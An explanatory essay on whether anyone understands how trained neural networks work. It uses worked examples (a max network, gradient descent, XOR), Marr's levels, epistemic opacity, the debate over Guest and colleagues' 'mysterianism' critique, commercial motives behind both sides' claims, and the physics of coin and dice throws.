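# Do we understand how neural networks work? The comparison with dice, tyres and bumblebee flight

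## What is known about a trained network, and what is disputed

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. An automatic process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights using examples. Chatbots and image generators run on these networks. Many people who build these networks say that nobody knows how they work. Others find that absurd, because people designed these programs, wrote down every equation in them and can read every number.

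Matt Welsh, a computer scientist, wrote in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in January 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Robin K. Hill replied on the magazine's blog in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, which ends with the opposite claim, "we know exactly how deep learning works". (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.) *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, records that heads of leading AI laboratories have conceded Welsh's point. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call claims like Welsh's mysticism.

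People on each side disagree among themselves. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the extreme position that nobody understands a neural network and nobody ever will, because any theory of one would have to include the values of billions of weights. The forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* is milder than its title. It says that researchers understand the training and the architecture, but not the algorithms that training produces. On the other side, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Axios's *AI's scariest mystery* (2023), called the black-box claim "vastly exaggerated". He argued that researchers already have excellent tools for reverse-engineering networks, and that culture and funding hold them back. Hill also denies the mystery, but disagrees with Narayanan about whether there is much to look for. Hill thinks the usual search is misguided,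 because there is no reason to expect a network that recognises dogs to contain a part for wet noses.

Critics of the "nobody knows" claim also draw comparisons with things that people wrongly call mysterious. Nobody can predict a throw of dice, but this does not mean that the physics of dice is unknown, because predicting an outcome is different from understanding the mechanism. Cars hold the road even though engineers calculate a tyre's grip from a fitted curve, a formula whose constants they choose to match measurements rather than derive from a theory of rubber on road. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), AI companies make a similar argument about their own products. They do not dispute the lack of understanding, but argue that people need not fully understand a technology to trust it.

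Scientists supposedly proved that bumblebees cannot fly. Science News traced one appearance of this claim to a *Popular Science* article about drag racing and said the claim appeared regularly in magazines and newspapers. Since bees do fly, either the proof or the story about it is wrong. Similarly, a "mystery" about neural networks can be just a bad model that people keep repeating. The dice, tyre and bumblebee comparisons concern different things (prediction, theory and a mistaken calculation), so one could apply to neural networks even if another does not.

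### From weights to an answer

The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a neural network as a convenient way to specify a flexible set of functions, built from many simple blocks called neurons. A function is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. "Flexible" means that the builders fix the general form of the rule, and the weights determine the particular rule.

Each neuron does a simple calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed operation to the sum. The most common operation replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result goes to the next layer of neurons.

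A network with three neurons can return the larger of any two numbers, a and b. The first neuron computes a − b, the second b, and the third −b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first neuron's result plus the second's minus the third's. For the inputs 7 and 5, the neurons produce 2, 5 and 0, so the output is 7. For 3 and 5, they produce 0, 5 and 0, so the output is 5. The network has nine weights: 1 and −1 for the first neuron, 0 and 1 for the second, 0 and −1 for the third, and 1, 1 and −1 for the output.

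A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights held fixed. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, also works by forward passes. It takes words, or pieces of words, coded as lists of numbers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. Its arithmetic includes a few more operations, which are just as explicit.

A person can pick the weights by hand for a network that has only nine. Language models have billions or even trillions, and researchers do not know how to choose good values for them in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. Researchers instead start with random values and adjust them through training.

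### One step of training

Training needs examples, an objective and an update rule. The objective is a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual update rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and a prediction of w·x. Suppose that w starts at 1, the input x is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The forward pass gives 1·2 = 2. With the squared difference as the objective, the error is

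(2 − 6)² = 16.

The gradient is the slope of this error as w changes. Calculus gives it as

2·(w·x − 6)·x = 2·(−4)·2 = −16.

The minus sign shows that raising w would lower the error. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

new w = 1 − 0.1·(−16) = 2.6.

The prediction is now 5.2 and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. Another step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3, the value that makes the prediction exactly 6. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have raised w to 5.8 and the squared error to 31.36, and each later step would have increased the error further. Builders choose the step size partly by trial.

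The rule is the same for a network with billions of weights, but every step then requires billions of slopes. Backpropagation reduces the computation by working backwards through the layers and reusing intermediate results. Pedro Domingos, in an interview for the University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020), described it as an efficient way of carrying out gradient descent on a neural network. For a language model, the basic objective is to predict the next word in a stretch of text, and training repeats the guess and the correction trillions of times. Later rounds of training, which turn the result into a chatbot, adjust the same weights to make the kind of answer the company wants more likely.

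Adding weights can also allow more than one solution. In the one-weight example, only w = 3 gives the right answer. A model with two weights and two inputs predicts w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. If it is trained on a single example in which both inputs are 2 and the answer is again 6, any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits perfectly. The starting weights determine which pair training reaches, because the two slopes are always equal and the difference between the weights therefore never changes. With the same step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends at 2 and 1 if it starts from 1 and 0, and at 1 and 2 if it starts from 0 and 1.

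The two finished networks give the same outputs on all the training data. On a new example with inputs 2 and 0, one outputs 4 and the other outputs 2. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Here the starting point determines whether a network generalises, not the data or the objective. In a large network, very many combinations of weights fit the data about equally well, and the builders do not choose among them directly. The starting values, the order of the examples and the architecture all influence which combination training reaches.

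### What the builders chose

Every part of the training procedure, including the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, is a choice that somebody made and wrote down. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, says we are guaranteed to understand these things, since nobody could run the code without first writing it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects.

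After a network is trained, its builders can print out every weight, record what every neuron produces during a forward pass, and change any of these numbers and run the network again. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which no neuroscientist has ever had.

They did not choose the value of any particular weight, what any given neuron responds to, or the learned computation, which is the method by which the network gets from input to output. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, the 100 lines of code produce millions of weights, and these contain whatever the network has learned about what many kinds of object look like. Gyges makes much the same point about poems. A language model writes a poem about bees because someone asked for one and because its training data contained poems and text about bees, but the training code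 does not show how the weights produce the poem.

### Three ways to describe a chess program

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s, gave researchers a standard way to separate these kinds of knowledge. He distinguished three levels of analysis: the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or mathematical parts in which the algorithm runs.

People wrote older chess programs line by line. The task of such a program is to take a position and return a good legal move. Its algorithm might be to list every legal move, follow each one through the next three moves of the game, add up the value of the pieces left on the board (one point for a pawn, nine for a queen) and choose the move that leads to the best total. Its parts are lines of code and, beneath them, the circuits of a processor. The same algorithm could run on a different chip, or a person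 could work through it on paper.

Anyone who knows the chess program's algorithm can see at once that it will take a pawn even when doing so loses the queen four moves later. Someone who knows only that the program's task is to win cannot predict this, and neither can an engineer who has a complete circuit diagram and knows how each instruction executes. A rival program that looked positions up in a huge table of old games would perform the same task on the same chip, but with quite different weaknesses. It would fail in any position missing from the table.

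All three descriptions exist for the chess program, because the programmer had to decide on the algorithm before writing the code. The builders of a neural network specify only its task and its parts. For a language model, "it predicts the next word" describes the task, and "it multiplies and adds" describes the parts. Gyges accepts both descriptions, including the dismissive one that the model is glorified autocomplete. Nobody planned the algorithmic level, meaning the representations the network uses and the steps it performs on them.

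Even the top-level description needs a little care, because the objective covers only what the builders asked for on the examples they supplied. Hill mentions that many image classifiers rely on spurious links between a subject and its background, so on some pictures they are in effect performing a different task from the one they were set.

### Five things that "understanding" can mean

A feeling of insight does not show that someone understands how neural networks work. Beisbart sets the feeling aside at the start of *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a survey of what philosophers have said about scientific understanding, because people have had it about explanations that turned out to explain very little. Understanding still covers several different achievements, and a person can have some of them without the others.

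One kind of understanding is knowing how to make a thing. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and reliably get a tomato plant with no idea how the plant works. Knowing how to make a neural network is still real knowledge, and it is detailed enough that anyone with the data and the computers can repeat the process.

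Another kind of understanding is knowing the laws that govern the parts. This knowledge is complete for neural networks, as it seldom is in biology, because every neuron follows a formula that someone wrote. But knowing the laws of the parts doesn't necessarily give us laws about the whole. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that researchers have no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form internal concepts, or of why some abilities appear abruptly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) agrees that the principles are still missing but predicts that they will be found, much as people built aeroplanes by trial and error and worked out much of the aerodynamics afterwards.

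People can also predict what a thing will do without being able to explain it. Beisbart describes networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather, using almost no scientific knowledge about weather. The networks used data from two earlier times to predict four variables, such as temperature near the ground, across the whole globe. An ensemble of 32 of them did only slightly worse than a leading European forecasting model. Forecasters could rely on these predictions without knowing why it was going to rain.

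The easy way to predict what a network will do is to run it. Predicting its behaviour without running it is harder. If testers draw a large random sample from the cases the network will meet, they can use simple statistics to bound how often it will fail on the rest. *AI and World Models* argues that a network which passes a test case has passed that case "and nothing more", which is therefore too strong for ordinary inputs. The bound does not apply to inputs of a new kind. The two small networks that gave the same output on their training example but different outputs on the next one show why.

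Marr's middle level of understanding is knowing the algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover the algorithm from a network's weights and internal activity. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found procedures for some simple tasks, but have also found that language models follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task, for no obvious reason. A correct account of how a model does one task may therefore not apply to a slightly different version of it.

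Lastly, someone may know what a given change would do. Many philosophers regard this as central to understanding. Beisbart describes Alison Hills's account, in which a person who understands why something happened can follow an explanation, restate it in their own words, and apply it to similar cases. They can say what would have happened had the facts been slightly different, and what would explain a slightly different result. Henk de Regt, another philosopher in Beisbart's survey, requires that people be able to draw conclusions from a theory without doing the exact calculation. Rerunning a network with altered weights shows what the change does, but only by doing the exact calculation.

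The three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers passes this test. Its third neuron matters only when b is negative, so deleting it should cause mistakes for negative b but not for positive b. This prediction is correct, and for −2 and −4 the output becomes 2 instead of −2. Removing or altering an internal part to see what it contributes is called ablation. It is a standard experiment on large networks too, where the results are messier. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several separate clusters of components doing the same job, and that after researchers switched off one part, other parts sometimes changed their behaviour and took over its function. If an ablation has no effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the part was not contributing.

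None of these achievements is all or nothing. Beisbart notes that explanatory understanding comes in degrees, because the abilities behind it do.

### Open to inspection and still opaque

In a 2022 conference talk, *AI3SD Video*, the philosopher William McNeill raised the remaining puzzle of how these networks can be opaque, as their leading designers say, when we know everything that goes on within them and usually their training data and design as well.

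The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in work on computer simulation in the 2000s. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing about it. Humphreys was thinking of programs that people had written themselves. Someone who wrote every line of a climate simulation may still be unable to follow the billions of steps between the starting conditions and the forecast.

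A network can be opaque in this sense even to someone with complete access to it, because they may not have worked out the relevant facts. The wiring and the nine weights (1, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1) fully describe the three-neuron network, but someone given only these may take a while to see that it returns the larger of two numbers. Until they do, the network is opaque to them, though perhaps not to a colleague who has seen this construction before.

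A person can make sense of nine numbers in a few minutes. Gyges points out that each word of a poem written by a language model depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the millions or billions of weights, and no one can hold all of that in mind. A computer can trace the dependencies, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in.

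Humphreys also described a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which a person's limits, not just their current knowledge, prevent them from ever knowing all the relevant elements. *AI and World Models* in effect puts large networks in this category, and adds that an artificial superintelligence would understand them no better. Narayanan's remark about reverse-engineering tools implies instead that the opacity is temporary and partly a matter of money. Gyges leaves room for a mixed answer, in which some of what a network does has a short explanation that nobody has found yet, and some has no explanation shorter than the network itself.

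## The argument that we understand networks because we built them

Guest and colleagues do not think neural networks are opaque. In a preprint posted on 7 May 2026, they borrow the word "mysterianism" from the philosophy of mind, where it means the idea that people can never understand the human mind. They write that saying the same of an engineered system with a known mechanism is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

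The argument starts from what the builders of a neural network know. They know its structure because they designed it. They also know what it is for and which mapping from inputs to outputs they trained it to approximate.

The argument then turns to the single neuron, also called a unit. Guest and colleagues point out that it does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions. To estimate the chance that a student will pass an exam, for example, logistic regression multiplies each fact about the student by a constant and adds up the results to get a score, z. It then converts the score into a probability:

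p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Statisticians have used this method for decades and don't find it mysterious. Guest and colleagues imply that nothing changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units instead of one, and that if we understand one unit mechanistically, we understand many.

On this account, the data is what people fail to understand. Guest and colleagues say that the big change since the 1980s has been "more data". They count nine thousand data points in 1988, 14 million in the image collection ImageNet in 2018, and essentially everything people had put on the internet by 2025. They compare a network to a database, which stores facts about the world without understanding them. The world that produced the data is still full of things we can't explain, and explaining them takes a scientific theory, not a model fitted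 to the data, whether that model is one logistic regression or a billion.

Guest and colleagues also do not count unpredictability as a gap in understanding. Experts understand pendulums (including the double pendulum, one of the paper's examples) and databases, even though both sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict or control.

Guest and colleagues also try to explain why so many experts would say something false about their own work. They say that "understanding" in these statements is an everyday word, not a technical term, and that people took it over because mystery helps to sell artificial intelligence.

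The complaint predates chatbots. In a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni used the word "mysterian" for the view that we know very little about what networks learn. He found the view surprising because the people who express it obviously understand an enormous amount about their networks. He also found it troubling because, if they are right, there seems little reason to expect that anyone will ever understand what networks learn. This second objection is weaker than the first, since a field that is only a few years old can still discover what it doesn't yet know. Yarkoni advised largely setting aside the question of what information a network contains and studying its architecture and algorithms instead, which is nearly the opposite of directing attention to the data.

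### What building a network tells the builder

The first step of the argument is correct, but limited. A black box, in the ordinary sense, turns inputs into outputs without showing how. The philosopher Chirimuuta thinks it is wrong to call neural networks literal black boxes, because their builders know so much about what is inside. Hill prefers "white box", and argues that networks seem mysterious because we habitually force their results into familiar concepts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to hold both views, calling networks "structurally transparent" while maintaining that their inner workings are not understood.

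Both halves of that description can be true, because they concern different levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies Marr's levels to language models and finds the gap in the middle one, the algorithm. Guest and colleagues list the structure, the purpose and the target mapping as known, and these all belong to Marr's top and bottom levels. Their list can therefore be correct and still omit the algorithm, which is what most researchers mean when they say that they do not know how a network works.

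Even if the middle level is only detail, some details matter a lot to the people who rely on them. Nobody needs every detail of a car to understand cars, but someone with diabetes who uses a phone app to add up the carbohydrates and vitamins in a meal would want to know whether the figures come from a database that experts have checked, and whether the app allows for nutrients that interfere with the absorption of others.

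The programmer of an ordinary app can answer these questions. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it, because they had put each number there for a reason. Nobody chose the weights of a neural network in that way. We built both systems, but only in Deep Blue's case does that imply that somebody knows the method.

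### Two networks for one small problem

We can test the step from one unit to many with a very small problem, XOR ("exclusive or"). It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No single logistic regression can do this. Call the inputs a and b. The unit computes a score, z = u·a + v·b + c, where u and v are its weights and c is a constant that training also adjusts. It answers "yes" when the score is above 0, because the probability is then above 0.5. XOR makes four demands on the score:

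- For inputs 0 and 0, c must not be above 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, u + c must be above 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, v + c must be above 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, u + v + c must not be above 0.

Adding the two middle demands together gives u + v + 2c above 0. Since c is zero or negative, removing one c cannot make the sum smaller, so u + v + c must also be above 0, which contradicts the last demand. No weights satisfy all four demands, so more data or longer training would not help.

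Two hidden units, meaning units that sit between the inputs and the output, are enough to solve the problem. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a unit outputs 1 when its sum passes some threshold and 0 when it does not. (A logistic unit with large weights behaves in almost the same way.)

One solution is to count the inputs that are 1 and check for "at least one, but not both". One hidden unit switches on when a + b is more than 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Another switches on when a + b is more than 1.5, which happens when both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit from the first and switches on if the result is more than 0.5.

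A different solution compares the two inputs. One hidden unit switches on when a − b is more than 0.5, which happens only if a is 1 and b is 0. The other switches on when b − a is more than 0.5. The output unit adds the two and switches on if the sum is more than 0.5, so the method is "first only, or second only".

| Inputs | Counting: "at least one" | Counting: "both" | Comparing: "first only" | Comparing: "second only" | Output of each network |
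|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same task, the same kind of units and the same wiring. They give the same output for every example in the task. Someone who knew only these facts could not tell which of the two they had.

The networks fail in different ways, though. If we delete the "both" unit, the counting network gets 1 and 1 wrong. If we delete the "second only" unit, the comparing network gets 0 and 1 wrong. They also give different outputs for inputs that aren't part of the task. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network adds them, gets 1 and outputs 1. The comparing network subtracts one from the other, gets 0 and outputs 0.

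So understanding one unit does not mean that we understand a group of them, at least if understanding includes knowing the method. In physics, people knew the laws by which balls collide long before anyone worked out how the pressure of a gas arises from the collisions of its molecules. The theory of gases was a new piece of understanding, even though the individual collisions followed the same laws as before.

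The XOR example also supports Guest and colleagues in one respect. Anyone can work out the method these small networks use from their weights, so knowing the parts can, in principle, lead to knowing the algorithm. For a network with billions of weights, someone still has to find out how to do this, starting from the knowledge that each unit resembles a logistic regression.

### What the general theorems prove

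Guest and colleagues make the stronger claim that networks are "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. Two mathematical results bear on this claim, and people on both sides tend to overestimate or underestimate what they show.

Universal approximation is the result that a network with one layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. With enough units, the network can stay within any chosen margin of error, however small, over the entire range.

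Such a network can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1, for example. Each hidden unit adds a jump at a chosen point. With nine units, which switch on at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the output is a staircase of ten flat steps. If each step's height is midway between the curve's lowest and highest values over that step, the largest error is 0.095, on the last step, where the curve rises from 0.81 to 1. With 99 units and 100 steps, the largest error is about 0.01.

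*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* says that results of this kind shed light on how networks can learn very complex tasks. They do show that networks have the capacity. But the staircase is a table of stored answers, and the theorem would hold even if no network ever did anything cleverer than look answers up. The theorem doesn't predict what the network will do outside the range or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

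Training can miss a solution even for XOR. Suppose a network of logistic units has two hidden units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient descent computes the same slopes for both units and changes their weights by the same amounts, so they stay identical and can do no more than one unit could. With one hidden unit, the answer depends only on whether a single weighted sum is above or below some cutoff, and we have already seen that no such rule solves XOR. The network therefore never learns XOR, even though two hidden units are enough to solve it. Builders avoid this problem by starting from random weights, but nobody has a general proof that gradient descent finds the best method a large network could implement.

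The other result concerns Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory. A single forward pass of a language model lacks this ability because it goes through a fixed number of layers and stops. A chatbot, however, runs a new pass for each piece of text it writes, and every pass takes in what the earlier passes wrote, so the text serves as memory. Computer scientists have proved that networks run in such a loop can carry out any computation if this memory is unlimited. In real models it is limited, as it is on a laptop.

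Turing completeness is enough to refute "only correlations" as a claim about what networks could do in principle. Sorting a list and checking a proof are algorithms, and it would be odd to call either a correlation. But the theorem doesn't show what a particular trained network does. Its weights might hold many shallow associations, or something like a chess player's calculation several moves ahead. Finding out requires examining the network, and researchers have done this for a few networks and recovered the algorithm.

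The same flexibility makes the middle level hard to fill in from general knowledge. A logistic regression can do only one kind of thing, so anyone who knows that a system is one already knows its method, but a large network could be doing almost anything. Gyges compares calling such a network "just statistics" to saying that rivers are just water, which is true but reveals almost nothing about any given river.

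### A network as a store of data

Comparing a network to a database shifts the question from how the network works to what it contains. The comparison is right that the contents are important. A network that has seen no text about bees will not write well about bees, and distortions in the data turn up in the output. Hill made a related point about word vectors, the lists of numbers by which some programs represent words. In one well-known system, arithmetic on the vectors for "king", "male" and "female" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Hill found this intriguing but asked how it could be otherwise, given that people's own writing and definitions supplied the structure.

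That explains why some such structure should appear, but not what form it takes or how a program uses it. On these points the comparison with a database becomes less accurate. Engineers write a database's search procedure separately from its data, and the same procedure works on thousands of different collections. In a neural network, training produces the contents and the way of looking them up together.

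A developer could build a database of chess positions, each stored with the name of the side that went on to win, and add a hidden routine. When a user asks about a position that is not in the database, the routine tries all possible moves, two moves deep, and looks for positions that are. The user gets an answer but cannot tell whether it came from the records or the search, or whether the search goes two moves deep or three. Even someone who knew every record in the database would have to study the routine to learn how deep it searches.

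The two XOR networks are a simpler example of the same point. Both have the same data, just four examples, all of which we know, yet they compute XOR by different methods.

A large language model also cannot store all the text used to train it, because that text takes up far more room than the model does, so whatever it retains is compressed. There are many ways to compress data. In a 2023 essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, the writer Ted Chiang asked readers to imagine a file with a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink the file would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. A table of the million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a short procedure for adding digits and carrying could both be called compressed versions of the data, but the procedure is far more useful because it also works for sums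 outside the table, such as 1,000 + 1.

A demonstration from late 2024 shows how little we may learn about a single answer from the training data. If Anyone Builds It describes how many chatbots at the time said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each internal position of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another model to summarise these records in English. When the small model gave the wrong answer, some of its most active positions were associated with the attacks of 11 September, dates in general, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model answered correctly.

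Anyone could have guessed that the training text contained decimals, dates and verses, but that did not show which of these affected the model's answer. The experiment at least partly showed this, because changing the suspected cause changed the answer. It was still far from a full explanation of how the model compares numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applauded at the end of the demonstration, noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

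Data alone do not determine how good a network is, either. Larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better than smaller ones. AlphaZero, a program built around a neural network, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to store, and human players have since learned new tactics from it. The games it generated can be counted as its data, but they came from the rules of chess and the program's own play, and chess players are interested in what the network learned from them.

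Guest and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that a fitted model is not a scientific theory. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, agrees with them to a surprising extent in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often find the predicted patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them. He disagrees with Guest and colleagues about what to do next, because he thinks looking inside the models can help people make sense of the patterns. That would be a poor plan if the models only stored the data, because biologists already have the data.

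### The recipe and its product

Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 paper could seem to support the argument that we understand networks because we built them. They conclude that a network is much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through the resulting connections, because the program is short and there are millions of weights. They conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules for how a brain develops and learns may be far simpler than the adult brain. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

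This advice on where to look is close to Yarkoni's. But it offers little support to Guest and colleagues, because the contrast exists only if the finished network is hard to understand. A biologist who knew every rule of brain development would know something very valuable about brains, but would not know from that alone how a particular person recognises a face.

Even the training recipe may be harder to understand than its length suggests. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns in the world a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding the dynamics of training. The people who design a network have full access to its training but may still not understand how it learns. The paper suggests that the complexity of training is a major reason.

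A rule can be easy to state and hard to follow through. The rule for the Mandelbrot set is to square a number, add a constant, and repeat. Mathematicians could easily write that down, but they still learned a great deal when computers first drew the set. In a network with two hidden units, we could work out on paper that units with identical starting weights stay identical throughout training. Nobody can do the equivalent for most of what happens when a model with billions of weights is trained.

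When Daniela Tafani shared the preprint by Guest and colleagues on Nexa, an Italian mailing list, a participant called Antonio objected that the real issue was reproducibility. He wrote that people can of course understand a neural network, since it is the result of mathematical formulas and anyone who runs them again will get the same result. But he said people cannot do this at home for a model the size of ChatGPT. He rejected the comparison with databases for a related reason: searching a table of 14 million records is quick, whereas even his own teaching model, with only 260,000 numbers, took millions of calculations to produce.

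This is a fair complaint about who gets to check the work of large companies, but it does not bear on whether anyone knows the algorithm. A university with enough money could repeat the training of a large model and get exactly the same weights, but it would still not understand the model.

### Who gains from a mystery

Guest and colleagues explain experts' claims of ignorance partly by the experts' motives, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic will try to use interpretability research to gain a commercial advantage in industries that will pay for explanations. He recommended export controls on chips to China, partly to give interpretability more time, and these would also hold back some of Anthropic's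 competitors. Such plans give Anthropic reasons to say that the problem is serious and that it is the company to solve it.

The word "unprecedented" is also hard to reconcile with a footnote in the same essay, where Amodei says that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail. His examples include snowflakes and human brain development, but also economies and cellular automata, which people made.

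People in the industry also sometimes describe networks in grander terms than the evidence supports. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that his job was trying to understand "mysterious black boxes that can do magical things". If someone concludes from this that the networks might be conscious, Guest and colleagues are right to object, because not knowing which algorithm a machine uses is no evidence that it has a mind.

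But admitting ignorance can also hurt business, because it gives customers a reason to refuse the product. Amodei notes that companies avoid using these models in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on their mistakes. In mortgage assessments, the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, which can prevent them from using a model they don't understand.

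The claim comes from researchers as well as chief executives. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who did early work on interpretability, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". That year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," a remark Axios later quoted. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), a post on an investment firm's blog, calls the idea a persistent theme across the industry and quotes a writer at IBM who says much the same about black-box models. All of these people have employers with an interest in AI, but their statements are fairly specific about what is missing, which is an account of why the models do what they do.

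Other investors have claimed the opposite. In a 2023 letter to the US president, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that people who wanted safety rules often mentioned that the logic of AI models was opaque, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm did not specify the advancements, but it concluded that they ensured the integrity of open-source models. The signatories included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. The firm later made the same claim to the UK Parliament.

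Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a forum of the US Senate, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) opens by warning that predictions of doom, offered with little or no data, could lead to "misguided regulations" that stifle innovation. If researchers could already see how the models reasoned, one of the main arguments for such regulations would disappear.

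Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Carmack then said he had not proofread what he signed. He called it "clearly incorrect" and said he did not care much about the issue. When pressed, Casado also acknowledged that the statement was untrue.

If Anyone Builds It, which collected these remarks, campaigns against the development of superhuman AI and has no sympathy for the firm, but the admissions came from two of the claim's signatories. People with commercial interests have said both that nobody understands these systems and that the problem has been solved, so we cannot use commercial interest to decide which claim to believe. In this case, professional researchers who studied the inside of networks said that the problem remained, and the investors who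 had announced its solution could not defend what they had written. As far as If Anyone Builds It could establish, neither the firm nor any of the signatories has asked the two governments to correct the record.

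## Dice: known laws and unpredictable throws

Newton's laws of motion cover everything that happens to a die between the hand and the table, but people still cannot predict how it will land. Guest and colleagues do not count unpredictability as a gap in understanding. Whether dice support their view depends on what we know about a die.

### From the hand to the table

A coin is a simpler case than a die because it has only two ways to land. In *The Probability of Heads*, Keller (1986) asked why people treat a toss as random when the laws of physics and the way the coin leaves the hand determine the result. To solve the problem exactly, he assumed a coin that has no thickness, starts heads up, turns end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing, as it might in sand or mud.

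Only two numbers then matter, the upward speed u and the rate of spin s. The coin spends 2u/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so

number of turns = 2·u·s / g.

If the answer is within a quarter of a whole number, the coin lands heads. Otherwise it lands tails.

A coin that rises one foot leaves the hand at about 8 feet per second and stays up for half a second. The statistician Persi Diaconis watched typical tosses under a strobe light and measured about 38 turns per second. At that rate, a coin that starts heads up makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 39 turns per second, it makes 19.5 turns and lands tails. To get heads every time, a person has to control the spin to within a little over 1%, and the height as well.

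The randomness in an ordinary coin toss comes from the person tossing the coin. Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way.

Bouncing makes prediction much harder. For Keller's coin, we can plot upward speed against spin and colour each point by the side that ends up on top. The colours form smooth stripes, alternately heads and tails, which get narrower as the tosses get more vigorous. Someone who aims at the middle of a stripe with a small enough error will get the side they want. Kapitaniak (2012) pointed out in *Randomness of the tossed coin* that the borders between heads and tails become more complex as the number of bounces increases.

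A die's flight after each bounce depends on exactly how its edge struck the table, so small differences between throws can grow. If every bounce made the difference between two throws ten times larger (an invented figure), throws that differed by a hundredth of a degree at the first impact would differ by a tenth of a degree after it, 1 degree after the second bounce, 10 after the third and 100 after the fourth. Kapitaniak wrote that only infinitely many bounces would make the result impossible to predict however precisely someone knew the starting conditions.

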